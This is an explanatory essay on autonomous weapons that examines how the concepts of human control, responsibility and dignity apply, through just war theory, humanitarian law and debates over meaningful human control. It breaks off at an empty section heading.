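# What human control, human responsibility and human dignity mean when weapons choose their own targets

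## What is an autonomous weapon, and what did control, responsibility and dignity mean before it?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention in those tasks. Navies have used one kind since about 1980, radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Engineers have since built the same ability into small flying munitions that hunt for radars and vehicles, and according to a disputed account of fighting in Libya in 2020, such a drone attacked retreating troops. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, agreed to continue the talks for two more years without opening negotiations on binding rules, according to News' *Why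 is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Much of the case against autonomous weapons is that a weapon which finds its own targets takes killing out of human *control*, leaves nobody with *responsibility* for wrongful deaths, and offends the *dignity* of the people it kills. Soldiers and lawyers used all three words long before this debate, but they rarely defined them, because the ethics and law of war assumed that a human had decided whom to attack.

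### A weapon defined by what it does

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how an autonomous weapon works. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war and works to protect war's victims.) After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as marking a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. When the two match, it applies force. The person who switched it on therefore knows what kind of thing it will attack, but not which particular thing, or exactly when or where. Nearly every dispute about these weapons arises from these limits on what the user knows.

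A remotely piloted drone leaves no such gap, because its pilot, even from another continent, watches a video feed, picks out a particular vehicle and chooses to fire at it. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes an autopilot that flies the aircraft to its station and a missile that steers itself onto a truck somebody has already chosen. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of a missile that a crew fires at one known air-defence radar. The missile homes in on the radar's emissions, which improves its accuracy, but the crew selected the target. If the crew lets the same missile attack any radar of that class inside a search area, the missile begins to work as an autonomous weapon.

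A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. It detects radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures, which takes no machine learning. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, expects machine learning to let weapons recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings. AI also adds some unpredictability. The ICRC worries that systems that go on learning after activation may strike in circumstances their users could not foresee, and it considers such weapons likely to be unlawful for that reason. The Russian V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming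 has cut the radio link. That makes it autonomous in the same sense as the Harpy.

Lawyers disagree about whether landmines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts a mine as an unsophisticated one, since a person lays it and the weight or presence of whoever comes along sets it off. Sari would leave mines out because, he argues, selecting means choosing between alternatives by some criterion, and a mine typically just reacts. He also notes that delegations in Geneva have regarded mines as a matter for the separate protocol that already governs them. His reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "select", and a definition wide enough to include every tripwire would not be much use for writing new rules. But the ICRC's grouping has some moral merit, because a soldier who lays a mine knows no more about who will set it off than a Harpy crew knows about which radar their weapon will hit.

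Even in a clear case like the Harpy, the machine does not do all the selecting. Sari illustrates this with NATO's targeting procedure, in which military staff gather candidate targets, check them against the law and the commander's aims, discard most and approve some. He argues that no fielded weapon can carry out that whole sequence on board. The weapon takes over at the end, when a person has fixed a category ("radars of this type") and a member of it remains to be found. A human choice therefore precedes every strike, which is why the ICRC objects to talk of weapons making "decisions". It remains an open question how much that choice determined.

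The United States has tried to draw a line here. Its policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in 2023, covers both autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests the line with an example. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, has the operator still selected the targets? It is hard to say, and the directive gives no answer. Nothing about the drones changed in those twenty minutes. The operator's choice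 went out of date. (The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, and the characterization that states adopted in Geneva that September, in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) one of the report's "positive elements", has to deal with the same border.)

### In, on and out of the loop

Newspapers and campaigners more often sort weapons by a person's place in "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person has approved that target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon finds and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

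The terms match official categories only roughly. Just Security pairs "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon with a supervisor is still autonomous under the US definition, because the supervisor can stop it but does not choose its target. US policy has never required a human in the loop, despite a widespread belief that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase did not appear in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive.

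One trouble with sorting weapons this way is that a person's place in the loop often depends on how an army uses a weapon, and the same weapon may allow several arrangements. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, who supervised while the drone ran a whole mission. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. A UN panel of experts described the Turkish Kargu-2, the drone in the Libyan account, as having attacked without any data link to an operator, while the manufacturer maintains that a human operator carries out its strikes. An observer who inspected the drone in a workshop could not determine which account was right.

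The other problem is that the terms describe whether a person has a say but not what that person knows. An officer who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks "approve" after a glance are both in the loop. This is one reason campaigners and many governments moved to the phrase "meaningful human control", whose meaning is also disputed.

### The rules of war that came first

Just war theory is a tradition of moral reasoning, going back to Augustine and Aquinas, about when people may go to war and how they may fight. Its rules for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) are mainly for political leaders, who need, among other things, a just cause, proper authority and no reasonable alternative to fighting. Its rules for fighting (*jus in bello*) apply to everyone who takes part. International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977,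 gives the rules for fighting legal force, and three of its principles come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both parts of the test can change by the hour. A tank is a military objective by nature and stays one. A hotel becomes one by use when troops sleep there, and stops being one when they leave and have no further use for it. People's immunity can change too. A soldier who surrenders or is left defenceless by wounds is immune from attack from that moment, and a civilian loses immunity only while he takes a direct part in the fighting.

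Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack that kills civilians may be lawful, and one that kills none by luck may be unlawful.

Precaution requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means that spare civilians where possible, and to call off the attack if they turn out to be wrong. The law explicitly assigns this duty to people. The ICRC concludes that all three principles presuppose human judgement about a particular situation, though not everyone agrees.

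None of this explains why soldiers may kill one another. Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern answer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers on both sides have equal moral standing, whichever side is in the right, because by taking up arms they become dangerous and lose the ordinary right not to be attacked. On his view, political leaders are responsible for the war, and soldiers for how they fight it. Defenders add that an ordinary conscript is in no position to judge whether his country's cause is just. The law of war also applies equally to both sides, which is defended on the practical ground that no army would follow rules that bound it and protected only the enemy.

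Jeff McMahan, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009), replied that self-defence does not work like this anywhere else. A guard who draws a gun on a bank robber endangers the robber but keeps his own right to life, and the robber gains no right to shoot him. For McMahan, a person loses that protection only by becoming *liable* to attack, which means doing something, such as becoming responsible for an unjust threat, so that using force against him does not wrong him. Soldiers who fight for a just cause by just means are therefore not liable, while those on the unjust side are, some more than others. McMahan and most who agree with him still want the law to treat both sides alike, since each army will always believe in its own cause.

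If Walzer is right, a man is a legitimate target because of his role, and a weapon's sensor can pick up some outward marks of that role, such as a uniform, a rifle or a place in a tank. If McMahan is right, whether he is a legitimate target depends on what he himself is responsible for, which no target profile could contain. A rifleman looking at a stranger 300 metres away cannot see it either, so by McMahan's standard, taken strictly, much ordinary soldiering is wrong too. An opponent of autonomous weapons who uses that standard therefore needs a further argument for why the machine is worse.

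### Where the three words came from

*Control* entered the law as a requirement that people control a weapon's effects. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Germ weapons are the classic example, since whoever releases a disease cannot control how far it spreads. The Hague Regulations of 1899 also required control over fighters, who had to have a commander responsible for his subordinates. Lawyers could apply both senses without asking whether a human had picked the target.

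*Responsibility* was part of Walzer's division of labour between leaders and soldiers, and McMahan made it the basis of liability. In law, it took the form of war crimes trials and the doctrine that a commander may be held responsible for crimes he failed to prevent. There were hard disputes, such as those over superior orders or how much blame a bomber's crew shares with the staff who planned the attack, but they were about how to divide blame among people who could clearly be held responsible.

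*Dignity* mostly concerned the treatment of people who could no longer fight. Killing an enemy who was still fighting raised no separate issue of dignity, provided the weapon did not cause needless suffering. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" against prisoners and the wounded, and ordering that there be no survivors has long been a crime. These rules rest on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and protects people in war under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even where no treaty covers the case. The clause is now one of the main ways ethical objections to autonomous weapons enter the law. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes an ICRC meeting that used it to frame worries about the loss of human agency, the erosion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity.

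When a person chose the target, control, responsibility and dignity all depended on that choice. If a gunner picked out a truck and fired, control meant his aim, and responsibility fell on him and on whoever gave the order. Dignity meant that if the men in the truck died, they died because another human being had judged them to be the enemy. Anyone who doubted any of the three would have asked who chose the target and what that person knew, so there was no need to define them separately.

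That picture was never quite accurate. Artillery crews fire at map squares they cannot see, and mines were killing people no one had chosen as targets well before anyone spoke of autonomous weapons. States wrote special rules for mines instead of rethinking control or responsibility. Some of these rules apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine, and in 1997 many states banned anti-personnel mines. Autonomous weapons are harder to cover with special rules because they include things as different as a gun on a warship and a drone over a city.

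### Four cases

Definitions are easier to judge against examples, and the same four will serve throughout.

Case 1 is an anti-vehicle mine under a road. The weight of a heavy vehicle sets it off, whether that vehicle is a troop carrier or a loaded farm lorry. The soldier who laid it knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or under whom. Such mines remain legal under restrictions, and Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether they count as autonomous weapons.

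Case 2 is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. It is modelled on the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and has since been adopted by more than twenty other countries. Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. Sailors normally supervise such guns, so a human is on the loop but has very little time to intervene. The target is a missile with nobody aboard, usually far from civilians. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, let commanders use supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, but not to select humans as targets. Few people object to this gun, and any definition of human control that ruled it out would need a very good reason. According to Sari, Britain's view in 2018 was that Phalanx detects targets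 but does not truly select them.

In case 3, software searches surveillance data and produces a list of suggested targets. An officer at a screen approves or rejects each one, and aircraft then attack the approved targets with ordinary bombs. This is not an autonomous weapon by any definition above, because the software applies no force and a human is in the loop. The case is relevant because a human formally chooses every target, but it is far from clear that this amounts to control if the list is long and the officer has only seconds for each entry.

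Case 4 is invented. An officer launches a loitering munition to destroy military trucks anywhere in an area of 100 square kilometres for six hours. Some hours later it hits a civilian bus that had carried soldiers that morning. The closest real weapon is the Harpy, which attacks radars, but a hostile radar is much easier to tell from its civilian surroundings than a truck is. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for military utility trucks could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

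The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses an example almost identical to the bus in case 4. It describes a bus that carries troops for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike, and argues that states should confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Two separate things may have gone wrong in case 4. The munition may have mistaken the outline of the bus for that of a truck, which better sensors might fix. But the status of the bus had also changed, and a sensor that read outlines better would not detect that. On the ICRC's view, the officer had to judge at launch every strike the munition might make in those 100 square kilometres over those six hours, allowing for all foreseeable changes. If a drone pilot had attacked the same bus in the morning, with the soldiers aboard, the attack might well have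 been lawful.

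## Do the rules of war need a human judgement, or only a right result?

Soldiers who kill the wrong people often do so out of fear, exhaustion or anger over a friend's death. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, built the best-known case for autonomous weapons on the fact that machines don't have these feelings. A machine also has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire at a checkpoint until the threat is clear, where a nervous soldier might shoot at the car. Arkin therefore thinks that engineers could one day build machines that obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, which prints his reply beside a campaigner's case for a ban, he calls the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and hopes that nobody will ever need to use autonomous weapons. But if people go on fighting wars, he argues, scientists ought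 to look for technology that protects bystanders.

Arkin asks only that the machine do better than the average soldier, whose conduct he rates poorly. His main evidence is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical command. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. The philosopher Don Howard, who defends Arkin in *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, finds the number of admitted and unreported crimes staggering. Howard also cites the American gunship that destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list.

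Neither example quite supports Arkin's conclusion. The abuses in the survey are the kind that happen on patrols and in house searches, and nobody proposes using loitering munitions for those tasks. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes a more general point in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). He expects that autonomous weapons will not directly replace soldiers, so there will be about as much room for human error and cruelty as before. At Kunduz, a program that checked the coordinates against the list and blocked the gun would have been enough. That is a reason to give a machine a veto while people continue to choose the targets.

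Comparing error rates is also difficult. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) warns against treating reliability as one simple measure. A sensor that rarely errs over open desert may err often in a town, or once the enemy starts hiding trucks under scrap metal. Mistakes also vary from soldier to soldier, whereas a software fault is present in every munition that runs the same software.

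Still, serious critics grant that Arkin could be right, at least in places. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes these weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than his own side usually admits. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that even a machine which only matched the average soldier's record would have a strong moral reason in its favour, because it would spare soldiers the psychological and moral damage of killing. The article treats this as a reason to continue research and not to ban the weapons for now, but does not conclude that armies should, on balance, use them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some of these weapons on the ground that they can share out the risks of war fairly, an argument that does not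 depend on adding up lives.

*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on Philosophical Disquisitions, describes a hypothetical choice between a soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement, but he is slow, misreads the battlefield and attacks the wrong people 20 per cent of the time. The machine has no moral judgement and attacks the wrong people 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who prefers the soldier must believe that something besides the result matters.

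### Judgement without a rule book

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argued that machines lack moral judgement and always will. In Danaher's account of their reasoning, engineers program machines with step-by-step instructions, so a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules, which nobody can do.

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that good moral judgement uses general principles at all. Proportionality shows why people find this convincing. Suppose the munition in case 4 finds two ammunition trucks beside a clinic. The treaties give no number of patient deaths that would be excessive. The value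 of the trucks depends on what the enemy intends to do with the shells and on whether the war is nearly over. An officer who decided in advance how many patient deaths destroying a truck would justify would soon meet a case where he was ashamed to apply that number.

But a machine no longer needs anyone to draw up its rules. Danaher replied in 2015 that engineers can give a system many sample cases and let it work out its own principles. That was only a promise then, but language models can now discuss dilemmas like the one at the clinic in ordinary prose, and they learned to do so from human writing. So the first step of the argument fails if "reducing judgement to rules" means writing them down. Purves and his colleagues could answer that a trained network is still a procedure, which its maker could in principle print out. That is true, but McDowell's point was about codes that people draw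 up and apply. Showing that no procedure could exercise judgement would take a theory of the mind, and Purves and his colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that judgement may need consciousness or practical wisdom, and are confident that machines will have neither. Danaher does not share that confidence, and a government writing a treaty should not rely on it.

A more recent version of the argument concerns learning systems. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that an experienced person notices what matters in a situation without having a list of what might matter. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss something that ought to make anyone hesitate, because its makers could not train it on every such thing. The argument is not decisive, because no army trains its recruits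 on every such thing either. Recruits generalise from what they have seen, and how well a machine does the same has to be tested.

Their point about opacity is harder to answer. When a system has learned its principles from data, neither its users nor its makers can see which features of a scene led to a given output. Arkin's own design avoided this with what he called an ethical governor, a component that would compare each intended shot with constraints written out from the law of war and block any shot that broke them. Lawyers could inspect such constraints line by line, though they would be as brittle as McDowell said. A learned system may handle unusual cases better, but the commander can judge it only by its record, which becomes a poor guide when the enemy changes methods. The argument from uncodifiable judgement therefore fails as a proof about all possible machines, but it leaves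 the practical objection that the more flexible a machine's judgement becomes, the less anyone can check it before an attack.

The weapons now in service raise this problem only indirectly, because they do not weigh civilian lives. Whoever launches a Harpy has to decide beforehand whether the attack is proportionate. Wood and Rebera are willing to leave some attacks to machines on these terms. They treat judgement as a limited resource, because a commander facing attacks on several fronts gets tired and starts to miss things. She might sensibly let a system shoot down incoming missiles by itself, much like the ship's gun in case 2, and save her attention for decisions that involve people. On this view, a human has to judge which shots can be taken without human judgement.

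### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had a further argument, meant to hold even if machines chose their targets faultlessly. The just war tradition has long held that a state must go to war with the right intention, and Augustine asked the same of the individual soldier. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires. If machines have neither, they can hit the right person but not for the right reason, so an army that uses them does something wrong.

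Their test case is a racist who enlists because war will let him kill people of an ethnic group he hates. He shoots only enemy combatants, and only when the law allows it. Most of us would still not want to send him if someone else could go, and from this they conclude that reasons matter even when conduct is faultless. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. They admit that armies occasionally let in sociopaths by mistake, but say that no decent state would recruit them as a matter of policy.

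The example is weaker than it first seems. Suppose the racist and an ordinary conscript each shoot an enemy machine-gunner in the same battle. The racist is a worse man, but it is much less clear that he did a worse thing, or that his victim has a complaint the other victim lacks. Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, objects that the argument mistakes what makes a person good for what makes an act good. Reasons matter, he says, because they change how people behave. We would keep the racist at home because we do not trust him with prisoners, and a machine that feels no hatred does not raise that particular worry.

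In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), Young reaches the opposite conclusion to Purves and his colleagues. He argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reason but may not. Only ideal soldiers, which no army has, would be better in this respect. Purves and his original co-author Jenkins had already conceded much of this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), written with Skerker. They write that the right-reasons argument "cuts both ways" and would favour replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons if most soldiers killed from evil motives.

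The objection also has an awkward consequence, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser noticed themselves. It does not apply to the mine in case 1, which chooses nobody, but it would apply to a cleverer mine that let farm lorries pass and blew up only troop carriers, because that mine would choose without reasons. They reply, sensibly, that the objection is one consideration among others and that sparing the farmers could outweigh it, but this shows that the objection carries little weight.

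The law of war distinguishes a soldier's intention from his motive. It forbids him to aim at civilians, whatever his reason, but has no rule against shooting a lawful target out of spite. With an autonomous weapon, the intention comes from the person who launches it.

### The power to refuse

A machine lacks mercy as well as hatred. Leveringhaus starts from this in what he calls the Argument from Human Agency. He says human agency in war is marked by a person's ability to refuse to carry out an order, and soldiers ordered to fire have often not fired. Once an autonomous weapon has matched someone to its target profile, it attacks. An army that removes people from the point where the weapon strikes loses the chance to change its mind.

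Walzer collected cases of this kind, which philosophers call "naked soldier" cases. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, had in his sights a man running along a parapet and holding up his trousers with both hands, but did not shoot. Wood and Rebera use such cases, in which the target is lawful, to show what a targeting system could miss even when it applies the law correctly. Leveringhaus argues that killing is rarely desirable even where it is permissible, and that pity is a good reason not to kill, but he does not claim that the man had a right to be spared.

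A soldier's power to refuse gives weak protection when the next soldier is willing to shoot. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath behind his own lines and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The power to refuse probably matters most against criminal orders, where a commander needs many people to go along with him. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and the villagers they were killing, and got some of the villagers out. Arkin's governor would also block unlawful orders, if it worked. But whoever controls the software could remove it, and a commander planning a massacre would have a strong reason to do so.

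Leveringhaus acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that much of modern warfare had already made refusal difficult. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots received coordinates and released their bombs from 15,000 feet without ever seeing the people below. He replies that the pilot still decides whether to press the button, whereas an autonomous weapon, once launched, leaves no such decision to anyone. But the officer in case 4 presses a button too. The officer differs from the pilot in how early the decision becomes final and how much is known about the target by then. The pilot can change his mind until seconds before the bomb hits a particular building. The officer gives up that chance as much as six hours ahead, before anyone knows which vehicle the munition will attack. An artillery crew gives it up less than a minute or two before impact.

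Put this way, the argument comes close to the legal duty to call off a mistaken attack. It also suggests a remedy short of a ban, either shorter missions or a radio link through which someone can cancel the attack. Neither would restore the chance Orwell had, because he needed to see the man.

Leveringhaus also accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving up the power to spare Orwell's runner, because sparing him is good but not obligatory. He puts the burden of proof on those who promise that autonomous weapons would save those lives. Arkin could accept that burden, and would say that he has been asking for the research that might meet it.

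### Killing between equals

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold however many lives the weapons saved, and they base it on why soldiers may kill one another. They start from Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides have equal standing, and they explain this standing by a duty people have to protect one another's rights. People meet part of this duty by supporting just institutions, including foreign ones. Supporting an institution means giving up certain claims against the people who work for it, so a foreign policeman who follows the rules of his job does not wrong a tourist by ordering him about. Similarly, we can think of a soldier who enlists as giving up his claim against attack, but only to enemy soldiers who fight by the rules, and they give up the same claim to him.

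The argument depends most on its next step, that only someone who can be under a duty can hold a permission of this kind. To be under a duty, a being must be able to tell a moral rule from a rule of navigation, and must understand that another person's life matters to that person as its own life matters to it. A machine has no life that it values, so it cannot understand this, however well it behaves. Soldiers have therefore given up nothing to machines. An officer also cannot lend a machine his own permission, just as an accountant entrusted with a client's papers may not pass them to another firm. A rifle needs no permission because the soldier does the targeting. A missile officer in a submarine also does the targeting, and although he is far from his target, he can still understand what he is doing.

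The argument avoids the problem of motives because a soldier needs only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons. The racist has it, so his lawful killings wrong nobody. But on this theory an army of sociopaths who enjoyed killing would wrong the enemy, just as an army of trained dogs or of children would. If one such sociopath and an ordinary rifleman fired from the same trench at an advancing soldier, the soldier would be wronged by the sociopath's bullet but not by the rifleman's, although he could never tell the difference. Some readers will accept this, but it makes the moral equality of combatants depend on facts about the enemy's psychology that no soldier could discover. That is odd for a theory meant to describe the terms on which soldiers face each other.

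A referee put a dilemma to the authors. If a weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is just a means by which the officer kills, and he has outsourced nothing. If it is good enough to follow them, perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their claims to it. The authors grant the point about simple weapons. This is a large concession, because it would be hard to call the Harpy, the ship's gun or probably even the munition in case 4 more than a means. They reply to the second half that a machine could follow the rules without understanding them. Soldiers break the rules through errors of fact (taking a camera for a gun), errors of execution (firing a moment late) and errors of moral judgement. A machine that made far fewer of the first two kinds could match a soldier's record without any moral judgement.

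The remaining objection is aimed at a machine that is advanced enough to do its own targeting but is still not a moral agent. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that such a machine can exist. He argues that a weapon never makes its own decisions but carries out conditional orders that people gave it in advance, so those people do the killing. Skerker and colleagues answer that if designers did the killing, soldiers could lawfully hunt down a retired engineer for an aircraft he worked on thirty years ago. This is a good argument that designers don't do the killing, but a weaker argument that the officer who launches the weapon doesn't, since he is a soldier with duties like any other. Skerker and colleagues insist that the officer does not count as targeting the people whom the machine picks out. Whether he does is the central question, and the answer depends on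 how much of the choice he made at launch.

Anyone who follows McMahan will reject the argument's premise, since he denies that soldiers on an unjust side may kill anybody. The authors know this. They say they want to explain why so many people, especially soldiers, recoil from these weapons, and that the explanation could hold even if the equality of combatants turned out to be false. They also limit their account to volunteers and basically just states, and leave the harder case of conscripts to another argument. Jenkins and Purves had earlier replied to Sparrow in an article that shares his title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argued that there was no real difference in respect for the enemy between using autonomous weapons and using accepted ones. The equality argument is their later attempt to find one.

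### Do the weapons make wars easier to start?

Critics also worry that a leader who can send machines, and so risk fewer of her own soldiers, may go to war where she would otherwise have negotiated. The roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey described the count of body bags coming home as one of the strongest restraints on military action. The philosopher Peter Asaro feared that robots would help leaders take an unwilling public into war. Critics have put this fear in terms of two traditional conditions for a just war, that it be a last resort and that the good it does outweigh the destruction. The second condition is a proportionality test for the war as a whole, separate from the test for each attack.

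Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, argue that these conditions are the wrong ones to focus on. To show that making war easier will do more harm overall, a critic would have to forecast a series of future wars and how each would affect the next, and there is no method for that. Blanchard and Taddeo also think that both sides confuse proportionality with precision. A small blast radius makes a weapon precise, but whether a war is proportionate depends on its aims and on everything else that happens in it. A leader who skips diplomacy because robots make fighting easy has broken the rule of last resort, but that is her fault and no reason to revise the rule.

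Blanchard and Taddeo are right about the rule. But a government deciding whether to ban a weapon may reasonably ask how leaders will behave once they have it, just as a legislator concerned about drunk driving may consider the price of alcohol. Blanchard and Taddeo leave room for this, since they say the feared wars might happen. They also argue that new weapons change what war is, so nobody can compare its frequency before and after. This is less persuasive, because historians could still count the dead.

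There is little evidence on how leaders behave. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen increased greatly once drones were available, but a commentary from the Oxford Martin School expresses doubt that this shows anything general about riskless war. Leveringhaus points out that nobody can say whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought each other without nuclear weapons. He adds that having more wars would not in itself be worse if the extra wars were just.

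Kosovo is the more troubling precedent. Blanchard and Taddeo cite Walzer's observation that once people believed their own side could fight with almost no casualties, they came to believe that it should. NATO's pilots flew at high altitude, and civilians bore more of the risk. Some critics also argue that NATO had not exhausted the alternatives to war.

Leveringhaus himself worries about smaller uses of force. An autonomous aircraft that needs no radio link could slip into another country and destroy a research facility, and the public at home might know little about it. Such a strike may not amount to war, so a government might order it without anyone applying the conditions for a just war.

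## What makes human control meaningful?

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier his ministry had issued a doctrine note describing an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target, reports what it finds and waits for a person to authorise the attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the ministry could show that the system applied the law of war properly.

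The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a person sets some limits on every mission, even a fully autonomous weapon's. If setting those limits counts as human control, a minister who promises human control commits to very little. The group therefore called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and named three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects there and why a system has proposed a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who judged the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

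The officer in case 4, who sent a loitering munition to hunt military trucks over 100 square kilometres for six hours, meets two of these requirements. The launch was a positive action, and everyone knows who ordered it. But the officer lacked the required information, because at launch nobody could say which vehicle the munition would pick or what would be next to it.

The words "over individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but thought that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Others who took up the phrase used it more loosely. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to make it precise again in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva.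 They began with two claims that most people accept. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals, without understanding why, does not really control the weapon. They named four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

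Roff and Moyes's most useful point is that the law does not specify how far apart, in distance or time, the strikes of a single attack may be. The law gives duties to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", so if an army calls everything the munition does in six hours one attack, a single judgement at launch covers all of it, and the law is weakened without being amended. Roff and Moyes would therefore require human control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement, and forbid a weapon from moving from one attack to the next without a new order.

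### Enough information to judge

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned against a definition so strict that nobody has ever met it. They had in mind the standard proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group that wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They replied that commanders have used weapons without a live view of the target since the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back. They count it as meaningful control when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, with a few seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on.

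They derived three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, those people know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its users, so that they can control it effectively. No single person needs to know everything, provided that each answers for his or her own part.

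By this standard, the officer in case 4 perhaps knew enough to have control if the army had closed the area to civilians and checked that they had left. If a bus route crossed the area, the officer did not know enough, unless tests had shown that the munition could reliably tell a bus from a truck.

The second component adds little to the existing duty of precaution, because any officer who can lawfully launch the weapon will satisfy it. Horowitz and Scharre recognise this, and describe one school of thought that treats meaningful control as a way of complying with the law and another that treats it as an additional rule. They decline to choose between them. Article 36 could hardly accept the first view, because the British doctrine it criticised also promised compliance with the law. The comparison with existing weapons is also limited, because the pilot's information is seconds old when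 the missile leaves, whereas the officer's may be six hours old when the munition strikes. Existing practice shows that control does not need perfect information, but it does not establish how much is enough.

### Control before the launch

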